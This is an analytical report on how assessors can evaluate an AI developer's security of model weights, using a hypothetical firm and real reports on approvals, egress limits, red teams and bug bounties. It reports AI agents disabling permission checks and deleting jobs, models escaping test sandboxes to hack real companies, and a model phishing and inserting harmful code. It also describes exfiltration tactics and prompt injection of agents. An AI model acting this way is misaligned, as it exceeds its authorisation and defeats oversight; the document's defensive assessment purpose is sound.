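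The second person may also approve requests without thinking about them. Anthropic's February report has some evidence of this from a different task. Before its coding agents run a command that isn't on a user's approved list, the user usually has to approve it. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and users stop paying attention.

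Northmoor's approvers are in much the same position. They handle 1,200 requests a year, about five per working day, and nearly all are genuine. The assessor can send test requests with false reasons and, with less effort, check the approval log. If approvers refused none of the 1,200 requests and typically answered within four seconds, requiring a second person's approval adds little protection. The same is true if two friends always approve each other's requests.

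The assessor should also check what an approval allows. An engineer who asks to restart a faulty server may get enough control over it to copy the weights, even though the approver thought the request was for a repair. The rule may also not apply to the 85 engineers who can change the software on the servers. The equivalent control for them is a review of every software change before it reaches a server. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security systems, and an assessor would ask which changes those are.

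### AI agents with their own access

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It needs a login, and often uses that of the employee it works for. The logs may then record the employee as having opened a file that the agent opened. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely used login credentials in ways its user hadn't intended.

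In a more worrying case from the August report, as ai.rud.is describes it, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs (computing tasks that other people or programs had submitted). Anthropic didn't log that employee's AI use, and its monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, so it found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks.

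No weights left the company in this case, but an assessor who had reviewed only the employee's permissions would have missed what the agents could do. If an agent had copied a file instead of deleting jobs, the company might not have noticed. Each agent should therefore have its own account, with fewer permissions than the person who started it. The assessor should test whether an agent can create other agents with more access than its own, and whether an employee can turn off the logging.

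AI can also weaken two-person approval on the reviewer's side. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but if one copy of a model writes a change and another helps a tired engineer approve it, both copies may miss the same flaw. An assessor would want to know which changes still need approval from a person who has read them.

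Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Until then, an assessor can't assume that the records include every agent. In an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its monitoring and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks, but said this standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

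### Limits on outgoing data

A person with every permission still has to get the weights out. If they send the weights over a network, the developer can make the theft slow enough to notice by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

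| Speed | 500 GB (compressed copy) | 1 TB (Northmoor's model) | 3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 67 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 93 days | 278 days |

In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had taken over much of its system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. By February 2026 it was describing its weights as "multi-terabyte", and any given limit is more effective when the weights are larger.

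A developer can't set the limit below what it needs to send customers their answers. Suppose Northmoor's servers together send out 40 gigabytes of text on an ordinary day, about 10 billion tokens at four bytes each. To leave room for busy days, Northmoor sets the limit at 80 gigabytes. A thief using the spare 40 gigabytes a day would need 25 days to take the whole model, or 12 and a half days for a compressed copy. The limit protects the model only if someone at Northmoor notices within that time that traffic has doubled.

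Northmoor also has to send new models to its cloud providers. At one megabit per second, a single copy would take three months to reach Cloud A, so there must be a faster route for approved transfers. This route deserves more of the assessor's attention than the limit itself. Before relying on the limit, the assessor should confirm that:

- it covers all the servers and sites together, including connections to cloud providers and backups;
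- the fast route leads only to approved machines, and every use of it needs two people's approval;
- the equipment that enforces the limit is separate from the servers, so that someone who takes over a server can't change it;
- nobody can raise the limit alone or without setting off an alarm;
- the system adds up traffic over weeks, since a slow transfer may look normal on any one day;
- someone responds to an alarm at night and on holidays, well within the time a theft would take.

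With the cloud providers' agreement, the assessor can check several of these at once by placing a harmless file of random numbers, as large as the weights, on Northmoor's servers and trying to send it out. The important results are how much of the file got out before the system blocked it and how long a person took to respond. The test doesn't cover someone who leaves with a disk, so the assessor still has to look at the people with physical access, many of whom don't work for Northmoor.

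### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

Northmoor agreed to include its cloud providers' staff in its promise. A public argument about whether Anthropic's promise included its own providers' staff began in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did.

A critic argued in an online post that Anthropic was probably breaking version 2.2 of its own policy. In it, Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against "corporate espionage teams", with no exception for teams at its cloud providers. Customers could use Claude in many of the providers' regions, so copies of the weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at a provider approved a theft, the provider's staff could give the thieves almost unlimited physical access to the servers and alter the entry records afterwards. The critic thought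 a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. Another participant thought even that was absurd, because the executives could go to prison and the company would permanently lose its customers' trust. Those consequences are a strong reason not to worry much about this particular theft, but they don't show whether Anthropic's promise was true, because it promised protection against a class of attackers whether or not they were likely to attack.

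Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but couldn't discuss specific partners. Another Anthropic employee said the scenario was outside the promise because the May 2025 revision had excluded "sophisticated insiders". This employee thought "insiders" could include people at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

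The critic had asked several people, who all took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the exclusion would then cover 50 to 100 people, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the providers' staff. Anthropic's text fits the narrower meaning better, because the footnote defining insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" and the ASL-3 report treats attacks on cloud providers as a supply chain problem.

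The same footnote is also unclear about which insiders it excludes. It defines them by their access to "systems that process model weights". A data-centre technician has access to such a system in one sense, but no permission to read the weights. The employee had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and after asking colleagues still didn't know why the policy used different words. Under the employee's reading, the promise covered technicians and managers without that permission. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

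The main disagreement after that was whether those people could get the weights out. Another participant argued that good cloud systems are built to stop their own operators. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro System so that even its most senior administrators cannot see customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that few data centres had adopted most of the measures in Anthropic's paper on protecting models while they run.

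NCC Group's finding is good evidence that one curious administrator couldn't log in and take the weights. An assessor would still have to check whether the review covered the servers that run Claude, and whether it considered people who can open the machines. The critic's evidence was also indirect, because Anthropic's providers might have adopted measures that most data centres lacked. The critic had the more natural reading of the policy but didn't show that Anthropic had broken it.

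Anthropic promises to stop criminal gangs from stealing its weights, but criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If Anthropic can't stop its trusted staff from taking the weights, it may also struggle to stop a gang that has taken over one of their accounts. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data help because they still apply to a thief who has a valid login.

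Anthropic could have settled the question of meaning in two sentences, by saying whether providers' staff count as insiders and whether "access" means being able to reach the machine or being allowed to read the weights. The factual question would have needed evidence from the data centres:

- a list from each provider of the jobs that let someone enter the server rooms, administer the machines or authorise either;
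- entry and maintenance records that the provider's managers can't change;
- proof of where the weights are encrypted, including while the chips are using them;
- a trial in which an outside team, with the provider's consent, gets a technician's access to an identical server and tries to recover a dummy model from it.

The trial would be most useful if the team repeated it with a manager's help. A system that stops any one technician might still fail if a manager can send the guards away, and the critic's argument was about managers. Anthropic could have given all of this to an assessor in confidence and published only the conclusion.

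The employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed corporate spies among the attackers it aims to stop and excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". The wording may soon matter for more people because Anthropic is building more of its own data centres, which led it to add goals for the physical security of data centres in October 2026. A technician at Amazon is arguably among the attackers Anthropic promises to stop, but the exclusion would apply if Anthropic hired the same technician to look after its own servers.

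## What penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties show

An assessor who has checked Northmoor's permissions and settings knows how its controls should stop a thief. Northmoor can test whether they work by inviting people to attack it.

In a *penetration test*, a hired team spends a limited time looking for weaknesses in systems that the client has listed, and exploits them to show that they are real. In a *red-team exercise*, the team pursues a goal, such as copying the weights, by any route the rules allow, and also tests whether the defenders notice. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Contracts vary, but the three usually differ like this:

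| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of systems | Most of the company, with some exclusions | A list of products and websites |
| Starting access | Often an ordinary account, sometimes design documents | None, or that of one employee | Whatever the public or a customer has |
| Duration | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | No end date |
| Whether defenders know | Usually | Only a few managers do | They know attempts may come at any time |
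| Result | Weaknesses ranked by severity | Each route tried, and when defenders noticed | One report per flaw |

Before a penetration test or red-team exercise, the testers and the client agree on *rules of engagement*. These state which methods the testers may use, who can stop the test, and what the testers should do if they find customers' data or a real intruder. Afterwards the testers write a report and the client fixes the weaknesses. In a *retest*, the testers repeat their attacks to see whether the fixes work.

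CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red-team exercise the agency ran at an infrastructure operator's request. A few of the operator's staff, the "trusted agents", knew about the exercise, chose the targets, and could tell the defenders whether an intruder they had found was part of it. In the first phase, CISA's team tried to get in and stay hidden. In the second, it staged 13 events designed to provoke a response.

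In one of these events, the team created administrator accounts. The operator had an alert for this, but it was switched off. When the operator turned it on and the team repeated the action, the alert appeared. An assessor who had only read the operator's list of alerts would probably have counted this one as working.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the company

AI developers also use "red-teaming" and "bug bounty" for tests of whether people can jailbreak a model. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 lists both under the company's protections against misuse and again under protections against theft. Testers for misuse try to get dangerous answers from the model, while testers for theft attack Anthropic's computers to find weaknesses that could expose the weights. A model could resist every jailbreak while its weights sat on a badly protected server, so jailbreak tests are no evidence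 about theft.

AI agents blur this distinction. If a tester hides an instruction in a document, and an agent working inside Northmoor reads it and copies a protected file, the tester has used a jailbreaker's technique to attack the company. A reader unsure which kind of test a developer is describing can ask whether the testers were trying to get an answer from the model or a file from the company.

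Anthropic discloses much more about its jailbreak tests than about tests of its infrastructure. For its jailbreak bounty, it names the model that participants attacked and HackerOne, the company that helped run the first version. It also reports that the bounty and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had found fixes. It says that "world-class" penetration testers and security red-teamers regularly look for weaknesses in its infrastructure that could compromise its protection of the weights. But it doesn't name them or say how long any test lasted, what access the testers started with or what they found. It says that outside audits led to important suggestions for improving its ASL-3 controls, but those audits examined the initial design.

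The plans Anthropic posted in October 2024 were more specific about what its testers would try. Outside teams would simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and there would be trial attacks on its physical security. Including these routes is useful because narrower tests often leave them out. In 2025 Anthropic confirmed that it had used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls, but it did not say which of these scenarios they had included.

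A developer could publish a letter, signed by the testers, stating how many days they worked and what goal they pursued, because a thief would learn little from either.

### Whether a bug bounty reaches the weights

Anthropic says outside experts look for weaknesses that could expose its weights, partly through its bug bounty. The ASL-3 report doesn't list the systems that bounty participants may attack, so a reader can't tell from it whether the systems that store the weights are in scope. To compare two developers' bounties, a reader needs to know which systems each one covers, which methods it forbids, and how much it pays for finding a route to the weights.

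Bounties mostly cover systems that the public can reach, and their rules commonly forbid phishing, bribery and physical break-ins. A participant who gets into a web server usually has to stop and report it, without checking what else they could reach from there. A bounty therefore tests the first step of a theft better than the whole route.

Inviting strangers to take a developer's real weights would be unwise, so Northmoor could put a dummy model in an identical store and offer a large reward to anyone who retrieves it. If nobody claimed the reward, a reader would still need to know how many skilled people had tried. Nobody records the hours of people who look at a bounty and give up, whereas contracted testers can report how many days they worked.

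Bounties and similar schemes find serious flaws. The security team at the operator in CISA's exercise had warned management about outdated software on a web server, but management had accepted the risk. The team then set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws, with or without payment. A participant broke in through the outdated software, which helped the team win management's support for a fix.

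The fix was a firewall, but the security team set it to monitor traffic without blocking attacks. The server also still contained a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely. The defenders didn't know about it and later concluded that it was probably left over from the disclosure programme. The agency's team found the web shell and used it to get in. A retest might have caught both problems.

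### How often red teams get in

CISA (2023) and CISA (2024) describe two more of the agency's exercises, and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports on another two. In all five, the team took control of the organisation's Windows domain, the system that manages the accounts and computers on its network.

| Organisation | Design | What the team reached | Whether defenders noticed |
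|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | Three months, starting outside | The domain, but neither of two target systems | No |
| Large federal agency, 2023 | Eight months without notice, including three working with the defenders | The domain, and a partner organisation's network | Not during the attack phase |
| Infrastructure operator with the web shell | About three months, starting outside | The domain and some sensitive systems, but not the industrial equipment | Partly, after an official warning about the web server |
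| Government services organisation, reported in 2026 | Starting outside | The domain, sensitive systems and cloud resources | Alerts went off, but the response was ineffective |
| Water organisation, reported in 2026 | Starting outside, then from inside | The domain, sensitive systems and cloud resources | It isolated the first three computers within 20 minutes |

CISA may publish its most instructive exercises, so its teams probably succeed less often than five times out of five. But it says that gaining this kind of access is "not unusual" in most of its exercises.

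None of the five was an AI developer. Many of the weaknesses involved Windows settings that a young company with mostly Linux and cloud systems might not have. Others, such as passwords in readable files and accounts with more permissions than they needed, could occur anywhere. According to eWeek, the agency didn't report any zero-days in the two 2026 cases.

The 2022 exercise shows how much a result can depend on the deadline. CISA credited the operator with a "mature cyber posture", yet the operator didn't notice the team even when the team tried to set off alarms. A login check stopped the team from entering one of the two target systems, which is evidence that the check worked. The team had what it considered a viable plan for reaching the other system but ran out of time, whereas a thief could have continued. If the operator had announced only that the testers reached neither target,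 the announcement would have been true but misleading.

Two of the exercises also produced direct evidence about copying large files. CISA reports that at the federal agency, a fault caused one of the team's programs to send out 8 gigabytes in one afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag the traffic as unusual. A thief who took that much every day could copy Northmoor's one-terabyte model in 125 days, less than the roughly five months that the team stayed hidden.

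At the operator with the web shell, the team tried to send out 1 gigabyte of mock data, but something, probably a proxy server, blocked it. The team then got the same amount out in 100-megabyte pieces. Defenders cut off the connection hours later. If the team had stopped after its first attempt, CISA would have recorded a success for the defenders.

### Starting outside or inside

In coverage of the two exercises from 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) treated the water organisation as a success, while *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) counted it as compromised. Both descriptions are defensible because they emphasise different stages of the test.

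Three of the water organisation's employees clicked on malicious links. Security staff isolated their computers after two, ten and 20 minutes, which cut the team off. The organisation's own IT staff then ran the team's program on an internal computer, so that the team could continue as if it had got in. From there, the team found a password for an account with excessive permissions and took control of the domain.

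The second stage was a fair test even though the defenders had already stopped the attack, because an attacker can send more emails next month, and one of them may arrive when the security staff are busy. Giving testers the first step also lets them spend their limited time on the later ones. Insiders already have valid accounts, so a fast response to phishing emails won't stop them.

A test should therefore start with the access of the attacker the developer has promised to stop. Northmoor promised to stop any one employee, so at least one test should start with the access of one of the 40 people who can read the weights, and another with the access of a cloud provider's technician. Even a long test can't check that promise if it starts with a customer's account.

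### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Northmoor has a serious path to its weights, meaning one that an attacker covered by its promise could probably follow. If a team then tests Northmoor and finds nothing, how much that should reassure the outsider depends, as with a year without alarms, on how likely the team was to find such a path if one existed.

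If 50 of 100 companies like Northmoor have a serious path, a test that finds such a path 60% of the time will expose 30 of them and miss 20. Those 20 will get clean reports, as will the 50 companies without a path, so 20 of the 70 clean reports, or about 29%, will belong to companies with a serious path. If the test finds a path only 10% of the time, it will miss 45 of the 50, and a clean report will lower the chance of a serious path only from 50% to 45 in 95, or about 47%.

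A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If testers copy a dummy model from a real weight store under realistic conditions, the outsider knows there was a way to copy weights out that day, even if earlier tests found none.

But the conditions have to be realistic. At the operator with the web shell, the defenders had removed the team from all but four computers when both sides agreed that the defenders would stop blocking it so the exercise could continue. The access the team gained before that agreement is strong evidence, but its later access is weaker evidence because a real intruder might have lost the last four computers too.

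Repeated tests help if each has its own chance of finding what the others missed. If a test finds an existing path 60% of the time, three independent clean tests would lower the chance that a path exists from 50% to about 6%. Matching a single test at 60% would take about nine independent tests at 10%. But if the same firm repeats the same test every year, it will probably keep missing the same path, and the later reports will add little evidence.

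Nobody knows these detection rates exactly. Northmoor could estimate them roughly by planting ten flaws in a copy of its systems built around a dummy model and counting how many the testers find. If they find six, the 60% figure is reasonable for flaws of that kind. The rate would be lower for subtler flaws, and lower still for attacks that only a state could carry out, since few testers can imitate a state.

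### How a narrow scope produces a clean report

Suppose Northmoor commissions two tests in the same year. The public sees only the result of the first, in a statement that "independent experts found no serious weaknesses".

| What a reader needs | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find weaknesses in the public API | Copy a 500-gigabyte dummy model out of Northmoor |
| Exclusions | Phishing, the internal network, both cloud providers, the backup | Break-ins at data centres |
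| Effort | Two testers for ten working days | Five testers for 60 working days |
| Starting access | A customer's account | A newly hired engineer's laptop and account |
| Findings by severity | Three low | One critical, two high, six low |
| Detection time | Not measured, because the defenders knew | Nine days after the transfer began |
| Retest | All three fixed | Critical finding fixed; one high finding still open |

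In the second test, the team finds the password for Northmoor's backup program in a shared folder. It uses the password to read the dummy model, then sends the file out at 40 gigabytes a day, the spare capacity under Northmoor's daily limit. The first team may have been just as skilled, but it could not have found this route because the backup and the internal network were out of scope. Its clean report therefore gives the outsider no reason to change their 50% estimate for that route.

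In the second test, the defenders stopped the transfer after 360 of the 500 gigabytes, so Northmoor could also make the reassuring and true announcement that a red team had failed to steal its model. A reader who knew how long detection took could work out that the theft would have been complete four days later. The retest confirms that this password no longer works, but a company that left one password in a shared folder may well have left others.

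Severity ratings can also be unreliable, because testers and clients can disagree about them. If the testers rate a flaw critical and Northmoor persuades them to call it medium, a count of critical findings won't include it. A short description of what each flaw would let a thief do is more useful than the rating, and Northmoor can publish one after fixing the flaw.

A narrow test can be legitimate. If Northmoor has just rebuilt its API, it makes sense to pay two experts to spend ten days testing only that. But it would be misleading for Northmoor to use the result to support a claim about the whole company.

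Brundage and colleagues warn that AI developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Outsiders often can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld bad findings. Suppose there is a serious attack path to Northmoor's weights, and the company commissions five independent tests, each with a 60% chance of finding it. If Northmoor publishes only its best result, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that the public will see a report that misses the path. A reader should ask for a list of every test Northmoor commissioned that year, including any that it stopped early.

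## Who can test a developer against nation-state attackers

Northmoor promised only SL3, so its testers had to imitate criminals and dishonest employees. To claim SL4, the level meant to defend against leading state attackers, it would need testers who can attack roughly as those states do, and few people can.

### What imitating a state requires

What a private firm may lawfully do in a test depends mostly on consent. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to break into a computer without authority. Northmoor can authorise attacks on its own systems, but it can't consent on behalf of Cloud A, a software supplier or an employee's family.

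| What a state can use | What a private tester may generally do | How a test can make up the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A stock of zero-days | Find or buy some, and use them on the client's systems | Give the testers the access a zero-day would win |
| Tampering with suppliers' products | Attack a supplier only if the supplier agrees | Slip a harmless altered part into a delivery |
| Break-ins and bugging | Enter the client's buildings with the owner's permission | Leave a tester alone with an identical server |
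| Bribed, threatened or planted staff | Offer fake bribes if the client agrees, but not threaten or blackmail anyone | Give a tester an employee's account and badge |
| Years of patience | Work for as long as the client pays | Start the testers several steps in |
| Secret intelligence about the target | Use public and commercial sources | Hand over network diagrams and source code |

Most of these substitutes come from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. According to the agenda, developers can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some of OC4, often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully imitate OC5.

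A substitute also changes what the test shows. If testers start with control of one server and fail to reach the weights, Northmoor learns something about its inner defences, but not how hard it would be for a state to take over that server. An honest summary would therefore be "a team that already controlled one server did not reach the weights in 60 days".

Time is the hardest part of a nation-state attack for paid testers to match. Mitch and colleagues found from providers' websites that commercial tests typically last two to three months. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an OC5 attacker with 1,000 people, who would put in 3,000 person-years over three years, or 1,200 times as much. Starting the testers several steps into the attack closes some of this gap, but nobody knows how much.

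### The candidates

Some security firms, such as Irregular, specialize in AI, while others test all kinds of companies. Two government bodies evaluate AI models: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, and the US military services have their own red teams.

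| Tester | Main strength | Authority to test a developer | Independence | Access to state secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI security firms | Knowledge of both hacking and AI | A contract | Developers pay them, and there are few developers | Not normally |
| General security firms | Attacking companies | A contract | Developers pay them, but they have many other clients | Not normally |
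| CAISI and the UK institute | Testing what models can do | Voluntary agreements | The government pays, but they need developers' cooperation | Possibly, through other agencies |
| NSA and military red teams | Imitating states | The developer's consent | The government pays, and may also be a customer | Yes |

No candidate is strong on every criterion. *AI Integrity* notes that conventional red teams usually lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may not know how a state's hackers operate. Northmoor would probably need a team with both kinds of expertise.

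None of these candidates appears to have published the result of an attempt to steal weights from a frontier developer. Their public records mostly concern other work, such as evaluating the models themselves. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that CAISI has tested models before release. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the risk of hidden backdoors in adversaries' models. A body can be very good at testing whether a model helps hackers without ever examining the building where the model is stored.

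The NSA and the military test networks by attacking them, but mainly those of the government and its contractors. Irregular sells security assessments and audits to frontier developers, though its disclosure in *AI Security Priorities* doesn't name any developer whose own systems it has attacked. According to Mitch and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in some cases to have hired outsiders to test their networks.

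Testers are also a security risk. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, list theft of the model, stolen logins and access that continues after the work ends among the dangers of letting outside evaluators in. The same dangers apply to a red team. If Northmoor gives ten testers its network diagrams and an insider's account, a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to hack the testers than to hack Northmoor directly.

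### Irregular's several roles

Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report that set RAND's security levels, and the firm sells tests to the developers who cite those levels. Three of its staff, including the chief executive, also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which calls for detailed standards for top-tier red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit if developers follow this advice, and that its researchers helped design the interviews on which the advice is based. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The proposal for red-teaming standards ranked second for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance, whereas a survey rigged in Irregular's favor would probably have ranked it high on both.

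Few people understand state attackers, so it is natural for them to write standards and also work as testers. The conflict of interest is more serious when a firm judges a particular client. Irregular could lose one of its few possible customers by writing a harsh report, and a firm that helped design a developer's defences would be assessing its own work.

In 2026, Irregular's tests for AI developers led to real break-ins. The tests measured whether the developers' models could hack simulated companies, but some models reached the internet and attacked real ones. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed within a week, and Google confirmed its own on 18 September. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed a password at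 one, which had the same name as Irregular's fictional target, and got into the other two with login details it found in public code repositories (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

In its reply, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it had checked the fictional name but missed an obscure real domain, and that internet access had been on by mistake. It reports that models left the simulation in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the problem hard to spot. Irregular says it has fixed the fault, made sure the affected parties were told, and found no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems. It has promised more manual review of what models do, an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and a white paper on safe testing.

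It also says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the affair is therefore more about managing a supplier than about four developers losing control of their models. This is a fair point about the cause, but Anthropic reported three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario, so "a single scenario" can't describe everything that went wrong.

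The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there had been in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it also gave no dates, didn't name anyone responsible for the fixes and offered no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. When the UK institute had a similar problem in its own tests, it named the models, counted the incidents and committed to an independent review.

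These were tests of models, so they don't show that Irregular is bad at attacking companies. But they are relevant to whether to hire it for a realistic attack on a developer, because a team using real malware on a live network has to know exactly where its tools can go. Irregular also said it timed its account to follow its customers' statements. This is normal for a contractor, but it means outsiders shouldn't expect to hear about a problem first from a tester that works for developers.

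Gekker and colleagues suggest safeguards such as changing assessors regularly, keeping auditing separate from advice, and letting the government make spot checks. Northmoor could adopt the first two now by hiring a firm that did not help build its defences and replacing that firm after a few years.

### How central banks test commercial banks

Financial regulators have found a way to combine government intelligence with private testers. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU. Both involve attacks on a bank's live systems, in roughly these steps:

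1. The bank and its supervisor choose the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as payments. A small group at the bank knows about the test, but the defenders don't.
2. Threat-intelligence specialists work out who would attack this bank and how, and turn their findings into scenarios. Under CBEST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the spy agency GCHQ, can comment on their work.
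3. A red team follows the scenarios. Under TIBER-EU, this stage usually lasts at least 12 weeks. If the team gets stuck, the small group can let it past an obstacle, and the report records that help.
4. The testers and defenders go through the attack together. The bank then agrees a repair plan, which the supervisor follows up.

The government can influence a test without revealing its sources, which is useful for AI developers. If an agency knew that a foreign service was approaching AI engineers with fake job offers, it could tell Northmoor's testers to include fake job offers without saying how it knew. Private testers would benefit from current intelligence this way, but they still wouldn't get a state's zero-days.

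The Bank of England publishes summaries of what CBEST tests find, without naming the banks. The same basic weaknesses keep appearing, such as poor control of passwords and permissions, badly configured or unpatched systems, staff who fall for phishing, and slow detection of attacks. CISA's red teams found similar weaknesses in other industries. These results don't prove that banks could resist more advanced attacks, because a red team that gets in through an old password has no reason to try anything harder. Northmoor would learn about its stronger defences only after it had closed the easy routes and repeated the test.

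Banks also have supervisors who can require such tests, whereas a frontier developer in the United States can decline them. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo these tests, normally at least every three years.

### Government red teams and staff vetting

Mitch and colleagues proposed in 2025 that US government red teams should test AI developers. Some of these teams use classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers work. They run longer campaigns than most commercial testers, and have practised on isolated networks that hold classified information. They already test defence contractors and infrastructure operators for free. Since at least 2022, military red teams have worked with national laboratories and universities to test AI systems.

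In the voluntary version of the proposal, a developer would invite the testers in. In the compulsory version, government testers would regularly attack any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A new regulator would receive the results. *AI Integrity* proposes a middle course in which trials would start as voluntary and possibly become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. Its tests would focus on sabotage of the model, but attackers could use many of the same routes to steal the weights.

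Developers have reason to hesitate, because government testers might see trade secrets or customers' data, disrupt the company's work, or find weaknesses that bring more government scrutiny. Developers and the public are at odds over that scrutiny, since an outsider would want it to follow a bad result. A promise to keep findings private would probably persuade more developers to take part, but would leave the public knowing less. Mitch and colleagues suggest publishing anonymous lessons with the developer's consent, which would help other developers but wouldn't help a customer judge Northmoor.

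Another problem is that the NSA might not be willing to tell Northmoor what to fix if it got in through a zero-day it wanted to keep using elsewhere.

The government would also need more testers. Military red teams struggle to keep staff and meet existing demand, and CISA's red team lost people in early 2025. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. These exercises build trust and teach the defenders a lot, but they can't show whether the defenders would notice an unexpected attack.

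A red team can imitate a bribed employee but can't easily tell a developer which employees might take a bribe. Mitch and colleagues therefore also propose that the government help vet staff, in one of three ways:

- **Security clearances:** full background checks and continuous monitoring, but only for US citizens.
- **Tailored checks:** a search for links to foreign intelligence agencies, for example, with the developer deciding what to do about the result. These could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
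- **Name screening:** the developer submits names, and an agency replies with a pass or fail.

Name screening under a former programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. But vetting can wrongly flag people, drive away foreign-born researchers and add to an existing backlog of clearance investigations. It is also better at finding spies than at finding someone with a clean record who badly needs money. At Northmoor, vetting only the 40 people on the official access list would miss the other 310 who have some route to the weights.

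### AI systems as testers

AI models could make testing much cheaper. The UK institute has built a cyber range, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but either result shows that a model can carry out a long attack without human help.

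A range still differs from a defended laboratory. Its designers make sure a route exists, whereas a tester at Northmoor doesn't know whether there is one. An attacker also has little reason to be quiet if nobody is defending the range. Suppose a model finishes an undefended range 60% of the time, and real defenders would have a 5% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. It would get through unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), so its success rate would fall to about 12%.

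The break-ins during Irregular's tests happened on real networks, but they don't show whether the models could breach a frontier developer either. The models mostly used weak passwords, exposed login details and well-known flaws. Irregular said that the company whose name matched its fictional target lacked several common protections. A frontier developer should be a much harder target.

An AI tester also has to stay within the rules of engagement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms the UK institute's August report that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that the model posed online as people who didn't exist, slipped harmful code into a real software project and tried to phish real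 developers, actions for which a human tester without permission could go to prison.

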